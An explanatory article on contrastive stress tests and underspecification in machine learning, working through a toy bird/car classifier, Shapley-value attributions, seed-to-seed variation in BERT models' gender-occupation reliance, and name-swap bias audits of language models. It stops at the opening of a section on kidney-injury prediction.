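# Contrastive evaluation of machine learning models and its role in explainable AI

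## Contrastive tests, underspecification and explanation methods

A contrastive evaluation, or contrastive test, compares a machine learning model's outputs on versions of the same input that differ in one chosen respect. For example, a tester might change only the applicant's name on a job application and compare the scores a hiring model gives the two versions. If the score changes, the model relies on the name. Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. Contrastive evaluation is distinct from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar inputs similar internal representations.

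Contrastive tests supplement the usual held-out test, in which developers set aside part of their data before training and then count how often the trained model labels that part correctly. Because the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data, a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about how it reaches its predictions. For example, photographs of birds usually have trees and sky in the background, and photographs of cars usually have streets, so a classifier can label both correctly from the background alone. The background is then a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it. The held-out test does not reveal that the classifier relies on this cue, because the held-out photographs have the same kinds of background.

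Explainable AI develops methods for describing why a model gave the output it did, so what a model relies on is also a central question in that field. Many of these methods assign each part of the input a number for its contribution. A contrastive test can check these numbers by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as its number implies. An edit that changes the output can itself serve as an explanation. Contrastive tests can also distinguish between models with the same held-out score, and the theory of underspecification makes this use the most pressing.

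### Underspecification and the near-optimal set

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020) gives the standard account of the problem. It defines a pipeline as the full procedure that developers follow to train and validate a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. The term applies to the procedure and not to a single trained model, which is just one of the predictors the procedure could have produced.

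Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of functions from which the pipeline chooses, for instance all the settings of the weights in a neural network of a given shape. Let $R_P(f)$ be the risk of a predictor $f$, its expected error on the distribution $P$ that supplies both the training and the held-out data. The near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$ holds every predictor whose risk is about as low as the best:

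$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Other authors call this the Rashomon set. A large near-optimal set does no harm if its members behave alike wherever people use them. The trouble starts when they agree on $P$ and differ elsewhere, because the held-out score then gives no reason to prefer one to another.

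In a small example of this difficulty, each picture has two binary features: *a* is the shape of the object (1 for a bird, 0 for a car) and *b* is the background (1 for nature, 0 for a city). The correct label is *a*. In both the training and held-out data, *a* always equals *b*, so only the inputs (1,1) and (0,0) occur. We compare four predictors, where an output of 1 means "bird".

| Predictor | (0,0) car in city | (1,1) bird in nature | (1,0) bird in city | (0,1) car in nature |
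|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a+b)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(a,b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Correct label* | *0* | *1* | *1* | *0* |

All four predictors fit the data perfectly and belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. A single picture of a car in the countryside, correctly labelled 0, would rule out every predictor except *a*. A picture of a bird in a city would rule out fewer, since max(*a*,*b*) also labels it correctly. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as desired. In this example, the missing information is that the label refers to the object. Which feature should matter depends on the task. As Teney and colleagues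 point out, colour may deserve priority over shape for recognising traffic signs.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older diagnosis, structural failure, in which the training data conflict with the intended use. The example would become a structural failure if blur hid the true shape in one picture out of ten, making the recorded value of *a* wrong in those pictures, while the background still matched the label every time. A predictor that follows the recorded shape would then score 90 per cent and one that follows the background would score 100. The best-scoring model would have to use the spurious cue, so any procedure that maximises the held-out score would push towards it. The original example has no such conflict. The predictor *a* has a perfect score and the desired behaviour, but nothing in the pipeline favours it over the other three. To fix a structural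 failure, developers have to change the data or the objective and accept some loss of held-out accuracy, whereas under pure underspecification they can get a better model without that loss if they have some further test by which to select it.

Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the ratio $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')/\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the whole class of models and $\mathcal{H}'$ is the largest subset whose members all have low training risk, all have low validation risk, and differ pairwise in their predictions on nearly every input from outside the training distribution. The predictors *a* and *b* meet the last condition, since they disagree on both of the unseen combinations. The condition is strict enough to exclude the pair *a* and max(*a*,*b*), which disagree only about cars in nature, though a user who photographs parked cars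 in fields would notice the difference. The definition also distinguishes underspecification from the Rashomon set, which is defined without reference to data from outside the training distribution, and from predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that make conflicting predictions on data from within it. Our four predictors never conflict on data from within the training distribution, so they show no predictive multiplicity.

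### Stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests

If the held-out test cannot separate the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, developers need a stress test, which uses specially designed inputs to check a behaviour that the held-out test does not. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

A stratified test divides an existing test set into groups by some feature and compares the model's performance across them. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D’Amour and Heller (2021) report a stratified test of a research pipeline that recognises skin conditions from photographs. Overall accuracy was stable across training runs, but accuracy within groups of patients with different skin types varied more than standard validation would suggest. Stratification needs no new data, but it can only test a model on cases already in the test set. In the bird example, all four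 predictors remain perfect when the held-out pictures are split by background, because neither group contains a picture in which shape and background disagree.

A shifted test draws its inputs from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a known way. D'Amour and colleagues tested models that detect diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and found that the random seed affected performance on the new camera more than standard validation suggested. The most familiar shifted test is ImageNet-C. ImageNet is a large benchmark of photographs labelled by the object they show, and ImageNet-C consists of its test images after common corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, varying only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 models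 was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 2.4 percentage points on images at the strongest level of pixelation. A model two standard deviations above the average therefore labels almost ten percentage points more of the pixelated images correctly than a model two standard deviations below it, and their accuracy on ordinary images does not indicate which model is better on pixelated ones.

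A model's performance on one type of image corruption was also a poor predictor of its performance on another. D'Amour and Heller plot the 50 models across pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness, and the models' ranking changes from one corruption to the next. A much larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when the team varied the seed only in the final stage of training.

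A shifted test produces an average score, which can hide the rule a model uses. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of birds in cities and cars in nature. The predictor *a* scores 100 per cent and *b* scores zero, which is informative. But max(*a*,*b*) gets every bird right and every car wrong, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. Pixelation has a similar drawback because it removes texture, fine edges and small objects all at once. A fall in accuracy shows that the model depended on at least one of these, without showing which.

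The contrastive test compares each individual input with an edited version of itself, so only the edit can cause a difference in output.

### Matched sets and what counts as a failure

Formally, a contrastive test uses a collection of matched sets. The tester starts from a base input $x_i$ and applies a list of transformations $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ to it, and the matched set is the resulting group of inputs:

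$$z_i = \big(T_1(x_i),\, T_2(x_i),\, \ldots\big), \quad \text{or in short} \quad z_i = (T_j(x_i))$$

One of the transformations usually leaves the input unchanged, so the matched set includes the base input. With the base input (1,1) and a transformation that flips *b*, the matched set is {(1,1), (1,0)}, a bird in nature and the same bird in a city. Between these two inputs, the output of the predictor *a* changes by 0, *b* by 1, (*a*+*b*)/2 by 0.5 and max(*a*,*b*) by 0. These changes separate the four models into three groups, although their results on the held-out test are identical.

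The unit of scoring is the matched set, and D'Amour and colleagues allow any measure of similarity or ordering among its members. One natural choice is the disagreement rate, the share of matched sets in which the model gives members different labels. It is easy to interpret but misses changes in output that don't cross the decision threshold. The mean change in output includes those changes, but positive and negative changes can cancel out. For example, flipping *b* lowers the output of predictor *b* by 1 at (1,1) and raises it by 1 at (0,0), so the signed average over the two base inputs is zero even though the model relies only on *b*. Taking absolute values avoids this. A score based on ordering suits tasks in which the correct answer is a matter of degree. It measures how often the outputs come in the expected order, for example whether a predicted price rises when the tester adds a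 room to a house.

Whether a change in output counts as a failure depends on how the edit affects the correct answer. A label-preserving edit, such as swapping the background in the example, leaves the correct answer the same, so any change in the output is a failure. A label-changing edit, such as swapping the object, alters the correct answer, so the output should change with it, and an unchanged output is a failure.

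This pairing has a counterpart in software engineering, where metamorphic testing checks relations between a program's outputs when the tester does not know the correct output for any single input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adopted this idea in CheckList, a framework for testing language software. Its invariance tests make edits that should leave the label unchanged, such as replacing one place name with another in a review whose sentiment the model has to judge. Its directional tests make edits that should change the label in a specified way. Neither needs labelled data, because each test checks how two predictions relate to each other. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of edits, including typos and synonym substitutions, to large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

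Label-preserving edits alone make a weak test, because a model that outputs 1 for every input passes all of them. If every base input is a bird in nature, max(*a*,*b*) also passes, because it still outputs 1 when the background changes. A label-changing edit, such as replacing the bird with a car and keeping the nature background, reveals the error, because max(*a*,*b*) still outputs 1 when the correct answer is now 0. The choice of base input matters just as much. If the base input is a car in a city, changing the background to nature changes the output of max(*a*,*b*) from 0 to 1, so the model fails the background test that it passed on birds.

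In every contrastive test, the tester has to decide whether an edit preserves the correct answer. That decision is a claim about the task, so measuring the model cannot settle it. The tester also has to make sure that the edit changes only the intended feature, which is trivial with two binary features but harder with photographs. For example, a bird pasted onto a street may have a visible outline, and the model's score may fall because of the outline rather than the street.

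### Retraining with different seeds

A contrastive test on one model describes only that model. To find out whether the pipeline determines the behaviour being tested, D'Amour and colleagues retrain the model several times, changing only something that should not matter. Usually this is the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They confirm that the resulting models have practically equal held-out scores, then run the stress test on each. If the stress test results differ between models, the pipeline did not determine the behaviour that the test measures.

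They judge the size of the variation against the spread of held-out scores, as with 0.024 against 0.001 for pixelated images. They also check whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores. If slightly more accurate models also did reliably better under stress, developers could keep selecting by accuracy and the problem would largely disappear. Finally, the variation should be systematic, reflecting different ways of solving the task and not merely scatter from one test item to the next. The four predictors would be extreme on all three criteria. Their scores on the background swap run from 0 to 1, their held-out scores are identical and so predict nothing, and each follows its own rule on every input.

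D'Amour and Heller write that in every domain the team tested, the small changes produced substantial variation in properties that matter when models are used. For example, language models' dependence on gender varied with the random seed, and hospital models differed in how much they used operational signals in a patient's record.

Changing only the seed also measures the noise between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language-model experiment, had compared training recipes on the assumption that a recipe run twice would give the same score twice. It then fixed the data, the settings and the number of training steps and varied only the seed. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the usual error bar was 3.4 percentage points either way, which covers only the sampling error that comes from the choice of benchmark items. The variation between training runs was roughly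 twice as large. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) addresses this problem in medical imaging, where papers often claim that one method outperforms another based on single trained models. It adds a term for seed-to-seed variance to the statistical comparison and shows by simulation how much more evidence a claim of superiority then requires. In contrastive tests, matched sets reduce sampling error because each input serves as its own control, but they don't reduce variation between runs. If the contrastive scores of two recipes differ by less than those of two runs of the same recipe, the test has not shown that the recipes differ.

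Agreement across seeds is harder to interpret than disagreement. It may mean that the pipeline determines the behaviour, but it may also mean that the failure is structural, with every good model using the spurious cue. The contrastive test still detects such a fault, but the spread across seeds is close to zero because retraining reproduces it each time. Changing the seed also reaches only those members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that the training method tends to find. Teney and colleagues observe that different initialisations do not always produce significantly different models. They therefore train several models together and add a penalty that pushes the models' input gradients towards being orthogonal, which forces the models to respond to different features. The gradients of *a* and *b*, (1,0) and (0,1), are already orthogonal, so this pair incurs no penalty. A second penalty keeps the gradients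 within the range of natural variation. Without it, the method could return models that agree on every real picture and differ only in their response to meaningless patterns of pixels.

### Feature attribution on the same four predictors

A feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the main methods, represents the attribution as a vector $\phi(f,x)$ with one entry per feature, where the model $f$ maps an input $x$ with $d$ features to a number.

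The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature moves by a very small amount. It is (1,0) for the predictor *a*, (0,1) for *b* and (0.5,0.5) for their average, which agrees with the flips. The predictor max(*a*,*b*) has no gradient at (1,1), because raising either feature there raises the output but lowering it does nothing. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a closely related network to show how both measures can fail. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat, so it coincides with max(*a*,*b*) on the four binary inputs. At (1,1) its gradient is zero for both inputs, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. In this situation, which they call saturation, neither measure assigns any importance to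 either input, although setting both to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy is to compare the input with a reference, or baseline, some distance away. Shapley values do this in a way that comes from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are "present". The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins, over all the orders in which the features of the full set $N$ could arrive:

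$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, an absent feature takes its value from the baseline. With baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the formula for *b* has only two terms:

$$\phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(1,1) - f(1,0)\big)$$

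Each bracket is a contrastive comparison in which only *b* changes. The first starts from a car in a city and the second ends at a bird in nature. For max(*a*,*b*), the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, so $\phi_b$ is 0.5 and, by symmetry, so is $\phi_a$. The Shapley value includes the effect of *b* when *a* is absent, so it reveals a reliance that no single flip at (1,1) can detect. A contrastive test that edits one feature at a time can therefore miss reliance on redundant cues, where either of two features is enough to keep the output unchanged.

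Because Baseline Shapley averages, it assigns 0.5 to each feature for the predictor (*a*+*b*)/2 as well as for max(*a*,*b*), so it cannot distinguish the two. The background swap at (1,1) can. The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. With (1,0) as the baseline, the Shapley value of *b* reduces to the single flip, and for max(*a*,*b*) it drops to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and a tester makes the same decision when choosing an edit.

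Conditional Shapley values define absence differently, which leads to a more serious problem. They set $v(S)$ to the average output over the data, given the observed values of the features in $S$. If birds and cars are equally common, the average output with nothing observed is 0.5. For a bird in nature, either feature determines the other, so the average rises to 1 whichever feature comes first, and each feature receives 0.25. All four predictors get these same values, because the calculation uses only inputs that occur in the data and the predictors agree on all of those.

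| Predictor | Change at (1,1) when b flips | Change at (1,1) when a flips | Gradient at (1,1) | Baseline Shapley from (0,0) | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| b | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (a+b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| max(a,b) | 0 | 0 | undefined | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

*Gradients and Shapley values give the entry for a first.*

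An explanation of this type has the same blind spot as the held-out test. It also gives credit to features that the model doesn't use, such as the background, which receives 0.25 in the explanation of predictor *a*. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same on real data when they fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features had a weight of exactly zero in the model, yet conditional Shapley values gave those seven non-zero attributions, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. A fairness auditor relying on conditional values could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected attribute.

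Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both definitions for different purposes. For a bank's lending model they prefer what they call interventional values, which, like Baseline Shapley, change a feature without regard to its correlations with the rest. They ranked each loan applicant's features by interventional and by conditional values, set the top-ranked features to their average, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is a contrastive check on an explanation, but it favours interventional values, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value equals the change in output from setting that feature to its average. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist wants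 to learn about the genes themselves, not which of several correlated genes a particular model happened to use. The lending case is the relevant one for asking what a model relies on.

The usual objection to interventional values, that they evaluate the model on impossible inputs, applies equally to contrastive tests. No training picture shows a car in nature, so the model's output on such a picture may be an accident of extrapolation. How much this matters depends on whether the edited input could occur in practice. Cars do stand in fields, and a classifier in use will receive pictures of them. But a patient record that combines a newborn's age with an adult's weight will never occur, so a strange output on it is not evidence of a fault that anyone will encounter.

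Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that readers often mistake these for the causal effect of changing a feature. A contrastive test does establish a causal effect, but only on the model's output. Editing a blood-pressure reading in a patient's record shows how the model responds to the number, not what treating the patient's blood pressure would do. Sarpong and Commey also conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

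The choice of method therefore matters when developers use attributions to look for underspecification. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, describes a proposal by Hinns and colleagues to train several models with one pipeline and compare their explanations. For the four predictors, conditional Shapley values would agree perfectly and would not reveal the underspecification, whereas baseline Shapley values would show three different patterns of reliance.

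Contrastive tests can handle redundant cues by editing features jointly. Flipping *a* and *b* together at (1,1) changes max(*a*,*b*) from 1 to 0, and a matched set with all four combinations identifies each predictor completely. But the number of combinations doubles with every feature, so twenty binary features give more than a million versions of one input. In practice, testers choose a few edits in advance and miss any cue they didn't think to edit.

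## Gender and occupation in identically trained BERT models

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on labelled examples of one task. English text mentions female nurses and male mechanics more often than the reverse, so the network can learn to associate gender with occupation during pretraining. It may still use that association after fine-tuning on a task where gender should not matter.

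In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues used word swaps to measure how strongly BERT models rely on this association. They pretrained BERT-large five times with different random seeds. For each of two tasks, they then fine-tuned each pretrained network 20 times, again varying only the seed, which produced 100 models per task. The figures below come from the 2020 preprint.

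### The similarity delta and the pronoun templates

In the first task, a model reads two sentences and scores how similar they are in meaning. Its held-out score is the correlation between its own scores and those that people gave to the same pairs. For the stress test, the team used short templates from Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, such as "a doctor is walking", in which "a woman" or "a man" can take the place of the occupation. The similarity delta for "doctor" is the difference between two scores:

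$$\Delta = \mathrm{sim}(\text{"a woman is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{"a man is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"})$$

In an invented example, a model scores the pair with "woman" 2.1 and the pair with "man" 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. The delta is 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5, so the model rates "doctor" as closer to "man". An occupation that the model associates with women would have a positive delta.

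The two sentence pairs form a matched set that differs only in "woman" and "man". The edit is label-preserving with respect to the meaning of "doctor", which applies equally to women and men, so the delta should be zero. This holds even if most nurses are women and a sentence about a woman is therefore slightly more likely to describe a nurse than a sentence about a man. The task is to rate how close the sentences are in meaning, and the sex ratio of a profession is not part of the meaning of its name.

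A single delta may reflect a quirk of one word, so the team computed deltas for many occupations and correlated them with the percentage of women in each, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A high correlation means that the model's deltas follow the actual division of jobs between men and women. If "man" is a little closer than "woman" to every occupation, perhaps because "man" can also mean a person of either sex, all the deltas shift by the same amount, and this error does not affect the correlation. However, dividing every delta by ten would not affect it either, although changing the gender word would then move the output only a tenth as far. The correlation therefore measures the pattern of a model's reliance on gender better than its strength.

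The second task is pronoun resolution, in which a model identifies which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The team used templates that Rudinger and colleagues had published in 2018. Each contains an occupation, a second person and a gendered pronoun, with enough context to settle the reference. An example of this type is "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair." The pronoun refers to the mechanic, whether it is "she" or "he". The delta is now the change in the probability that the model assigns to the occupation when the pronoun's gender is switched. A model that relies on the stereotype will assign a lower probability to the mechanic when the pronoun is "she". The edit is easier to defend as label-preserving in this task, because the sentence has the same single correct reading with either pronoun.

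### The spread across 100 models

| | Sentence similarity | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human scores) | 0.960 to 0.965 (accuracy) |
| Correlation of the deltas with occupational statistics | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between held-out score and gender reliance | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| F statistic for the pretraining seed, on gender reliance | 9.66 | 7.91 |

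The 100 models perform almost identically on the held-out test but differ widely on the word swaps. Measured by the squared correlation, the percentage of women in an occupation accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the deltas of the least gendered similarity model and 49 per cent in the most gendered one. A developer who trained only one model would not know where it fell in this range.

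The held-out score would not help determine how much a model relies on gender. With 100 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so 0.21 is at the edge of what chance could produce and 0.08 is well within it. Both correlations are positive, so if the relationship is real, choosing the most accurate model would tend, very slightly, to select one that relies more on gender.

No model came close to zero on either task, so they had all learned some of the association, and the seed affected how much. Retraining with other seeds and keeping the best result would therefore reduce the problem without removing it. The part that all the models share looks more like a structural failure caused by the training text.

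Webster and colleagues had already found that models with similar accuracy can differ in their gendered correlations. They compared BERT with ALBERT, a version that needs less memory. According to Google's *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models* (2020), the two were within 1 per cent of each other in accuracy, but their gendered correlations differed by 26 per cent in relative terms. Webster and colleagues advised developers to be "mindful of seemingly innocuous configuration differences". The models that D'Amour and colleagues trained all had the same configuration.

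### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the main axis of disagreement

Because each pretrained network served as the starting point for 20 models, the team could examine at which stage the differences arose. The F statistic compares the variation between groups of models from different pretrainings with the variation within each group. The preprint's text defines it as the between-group variance divided by the within-group variance, but a table caption inverts the ratio. Only the text's definition fits the conclusion, because the team reads large values as a sign of systematic differences between pretrainings. Under the caption's definition, a value of 9.66 would mean that the pretraining seed made very little difference.

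On the standard formula, with $n$ models in each group, the share of variance due to the group is approximately

$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+n}$$

With $n = 20$, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in gender reliance on sentence similarity and 26 per cent on pronouns. These shares are rough because they are based on only five pretrainings. They suggest that a developer who downloads a pretrained network inherits part of its tendency to rely on gender, but that most of the variation arises in fine-tuning, which the developer can repeat with little compute and then test again.

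The team also looked for structure in the disagreement without giving the analysis any information about gender. They took the 20 models fine-tuned from one pretrained network, recorded each model's similarity scores on the template sentences, and subtracted the average score for each pair. They then used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the pattern of deviations that accounts for the most disagreement. This component accounted for 22 per cent. If the models had differed only by unstructured noise, each of the 19 possible components would have accounted for about 5 per cent.

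At its extremes, this component reflected gender stereotypes. Models at one end gave low similarity to pairs such as "man" with "nurse" and "woman" with "carpenter", while models at the other end did not. The largest difference between these models was therefore, at least in part, how they associated gender with occupation. This component did not account for the remaining 78 per cent of the disagreement, and the analysis covers only one of the five pretrained networks.

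### Counterfactual fairness

These tests are close relatives of a formal criterion of fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, published in 2017, Kusner and colleagues call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the person's other recorded features, and $U$ the background factors that the attribute does not influence. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

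$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means that we set the attribute to $a'$ and let everything that depends on it change too. To evaluate the right-hand side, we therefore need a causal model of which features the attribute influences and how.

Garg and colleagues adapted the idea to text classifiers in 2019 in a way that avoids the causal model. They replace one identity term in a sentence $x$ with another to obtain $x'$, and require that

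$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

"Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness" gives the example of a classifier that rates "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The pronoun test on BERT also swaps one identity term for another, in this case "he" and "she".

The two criteria can disagree. Suppose a hiring model ignores names and pronouns but marks down applicants with career breaks, and women take more breaks because of how families divide childcare. Changing "Mary" to "John" on an application doesn't remove the career break, so the score stays the same and the hiring model passes the word-swap test. It could still fail under Kusner and colleagues' definition, because if gender influences career breaks in the causal model, changing the applicant's gender also changes their work history. A word swap measures the hiring model's direct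 reliance on the word, but not its reliance on gender through other features.

### What a swapped name signals

A related objection is that a tester who swaps names on an application changes only a word, not anyone's race or gender, and that word carries more than one kind of information. A first name can suggest a person's social class and, because names go in and out of fashion, their age. If a model scores "Tyrone" below "Connor", the cause could be race, class or some other association, and the tester cannot tell which from the swap. Social scientists who send employers matched job applications have faced the same problem for decades.

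Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much the choice of demographic cue matters for language models. They started with questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for, or whether an employer is breaking the law. They then signalled that the user was Black or White, male or female, in several ways. For the name swaps, they added a note giving the user's name, drawn from lists of the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Other versions stated the user's race and gender outright, included an earlier conversation with a real user from the group, or, for race only, rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. They sent 14.8 million prompts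 in total to GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

Race appeared to make little difference when names were the only signal. Compared with prompts without a name, Black and White names changed the answers in ways that correlated at about 0.99, and average outcomes for the two groups were close to equal. Dialect and explicit labels often gave a different result. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals gave racial differences in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The count for gender was the same. An audit using only one type of signal would have contradicted the majority of signals in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

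This is partly because the models often did not connect the names with race. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it answered "Black" for only 8.6 to 35.6 per cent of the prompts with Black-associated names, depending on the list, compared with 99.3 per cent of those with an explicit label. A null result in a name swap is therefore weak evidence that a model would treat users equally if their race were clearer.

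The opposite error is also possible. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to the dialect prompts differed from its answers to the standard English ones by 4 to 8 per cent, the largest dialect gaps of any model. Rewriting the prompts had also changed their vocabulary and sentence structure, and the model may have responded to those changes. The regressions included the race a prompt signalled, the race the model inferred and the reading level of the text. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations, and inferred race was significant in seven.

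The best reply to the objection is to accept it and claim only that a name swap shows how a model responds to names. That is still worth knowing, because the model will score applications from people with those names, and a lower score harms them whether it comes from an association with race or with class. For broader conclusions about race or gender, Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that people actually give off, reporting each result separately, and checking what else each signal changes.

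On this reading, the BERT results are fairly convincing. "Man", "woman", "he" and "she" explicitly indicate gender, so their meaning is less ambiguous than a name's. But the results only cover those four words in short template sentences, and a model that scored well on them could still respond to gender when a text conveys it in other ways.

### Seeds in audits of newer models

Audits of current language models usually test one released copy of each model. When they use several seeds, the seeds often control something other than training. Tonneau and colleagues ran LLaMA and OLMo2 with three sampling seeds each. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used three seeds for writing the edits. In its hiring experiment, a language model wrote paired variants of the input for each concept under test, and the study compared how often Gemma 3 12B accepted each variant. Gemma accepted women more often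 than men, by 2.0 percentage points with two of the seeds and 0.2 points with the third. For all nine concepts, the direction of the effect was the same with every seed. Because the model was fixed and its answers were deterministic, the tenfold difference in the size of the gender effect came from the wording of the edits alone.

Training many copies of a model is expensive, which explains why so few audits do it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller BERT-Base 25 times and released all the copies. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. They also proposed a way to calculate error bars for such collections. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the copies and, separately, a random sample of the test items, both with replacement, and recomputes the average score each time. The spread of these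 averages reflects the uncertainty from both the copies and the test items. They applied the method to gender bias in pronoun resolution, where they argue that it can detect effects that a single copy might not reveal.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct follow-up on models that generate text one word at a time, the type now in general use. It compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Scores on the gender-bias benchmarks varied a great deal, but the team suspects that this reflects small or poorly written benchmarks more than real differences between the models.

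The same doubt could apply to BERT, since the 2020 tests also used a limited set of templates. Two results are evidence against it. Models from the same pretraining had similar gender scores, which would not happen if the scores were pure noise. The main axis of disagreement among the fine-tuned models also corresponded to stereotypes, although the analysis had no information about gender. A different set of templates might still rank the 100 models differently.

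Studies that vary only the later stages of training support the general point in newer models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned each language model with three random seeds and measured cognitive biases of the kind psychologists study in people. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher score. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied somewhat less.

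Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a much sharper contrast in a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion parameters. They adapted it to 460 hours of recorded speech six times, using different random seeds. Across the six runs, the error rate on held-out speech of the same kind varied by 0.04 percentage points, while the error rate for Black speakers in another dataset varied by 4.68 points. The usual error bar for a single run was 1.76 points wide. The run with the lowest error on the held-out speech had the highest error on a third dataset, which consisted of volunteers' recordings. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the effect of the seed was much smaller on most measures but did not disappear.

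That last result leaves it uncertain how much the largest current models vary between seeds. Their developers train them on far more varied data than BERT had, which may reduce this variation. But Ginjala and colleagues ran a stratified test, comparing groups of speakers, and neither they nor the two language-model studies ran word swaps on many copies of a model as large as today's largest. Outside auditors cannot run that test either, because developers release only one copy of each model.

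## Time of day and laboratory orders in a kidney-injury predictor

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about one in five hospital inpatients in the United States. Doctors diagnose it largely from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Because creatinine rises only after the damage has begun, a model that warns doctors a day or two earlier could give them time to treat it.

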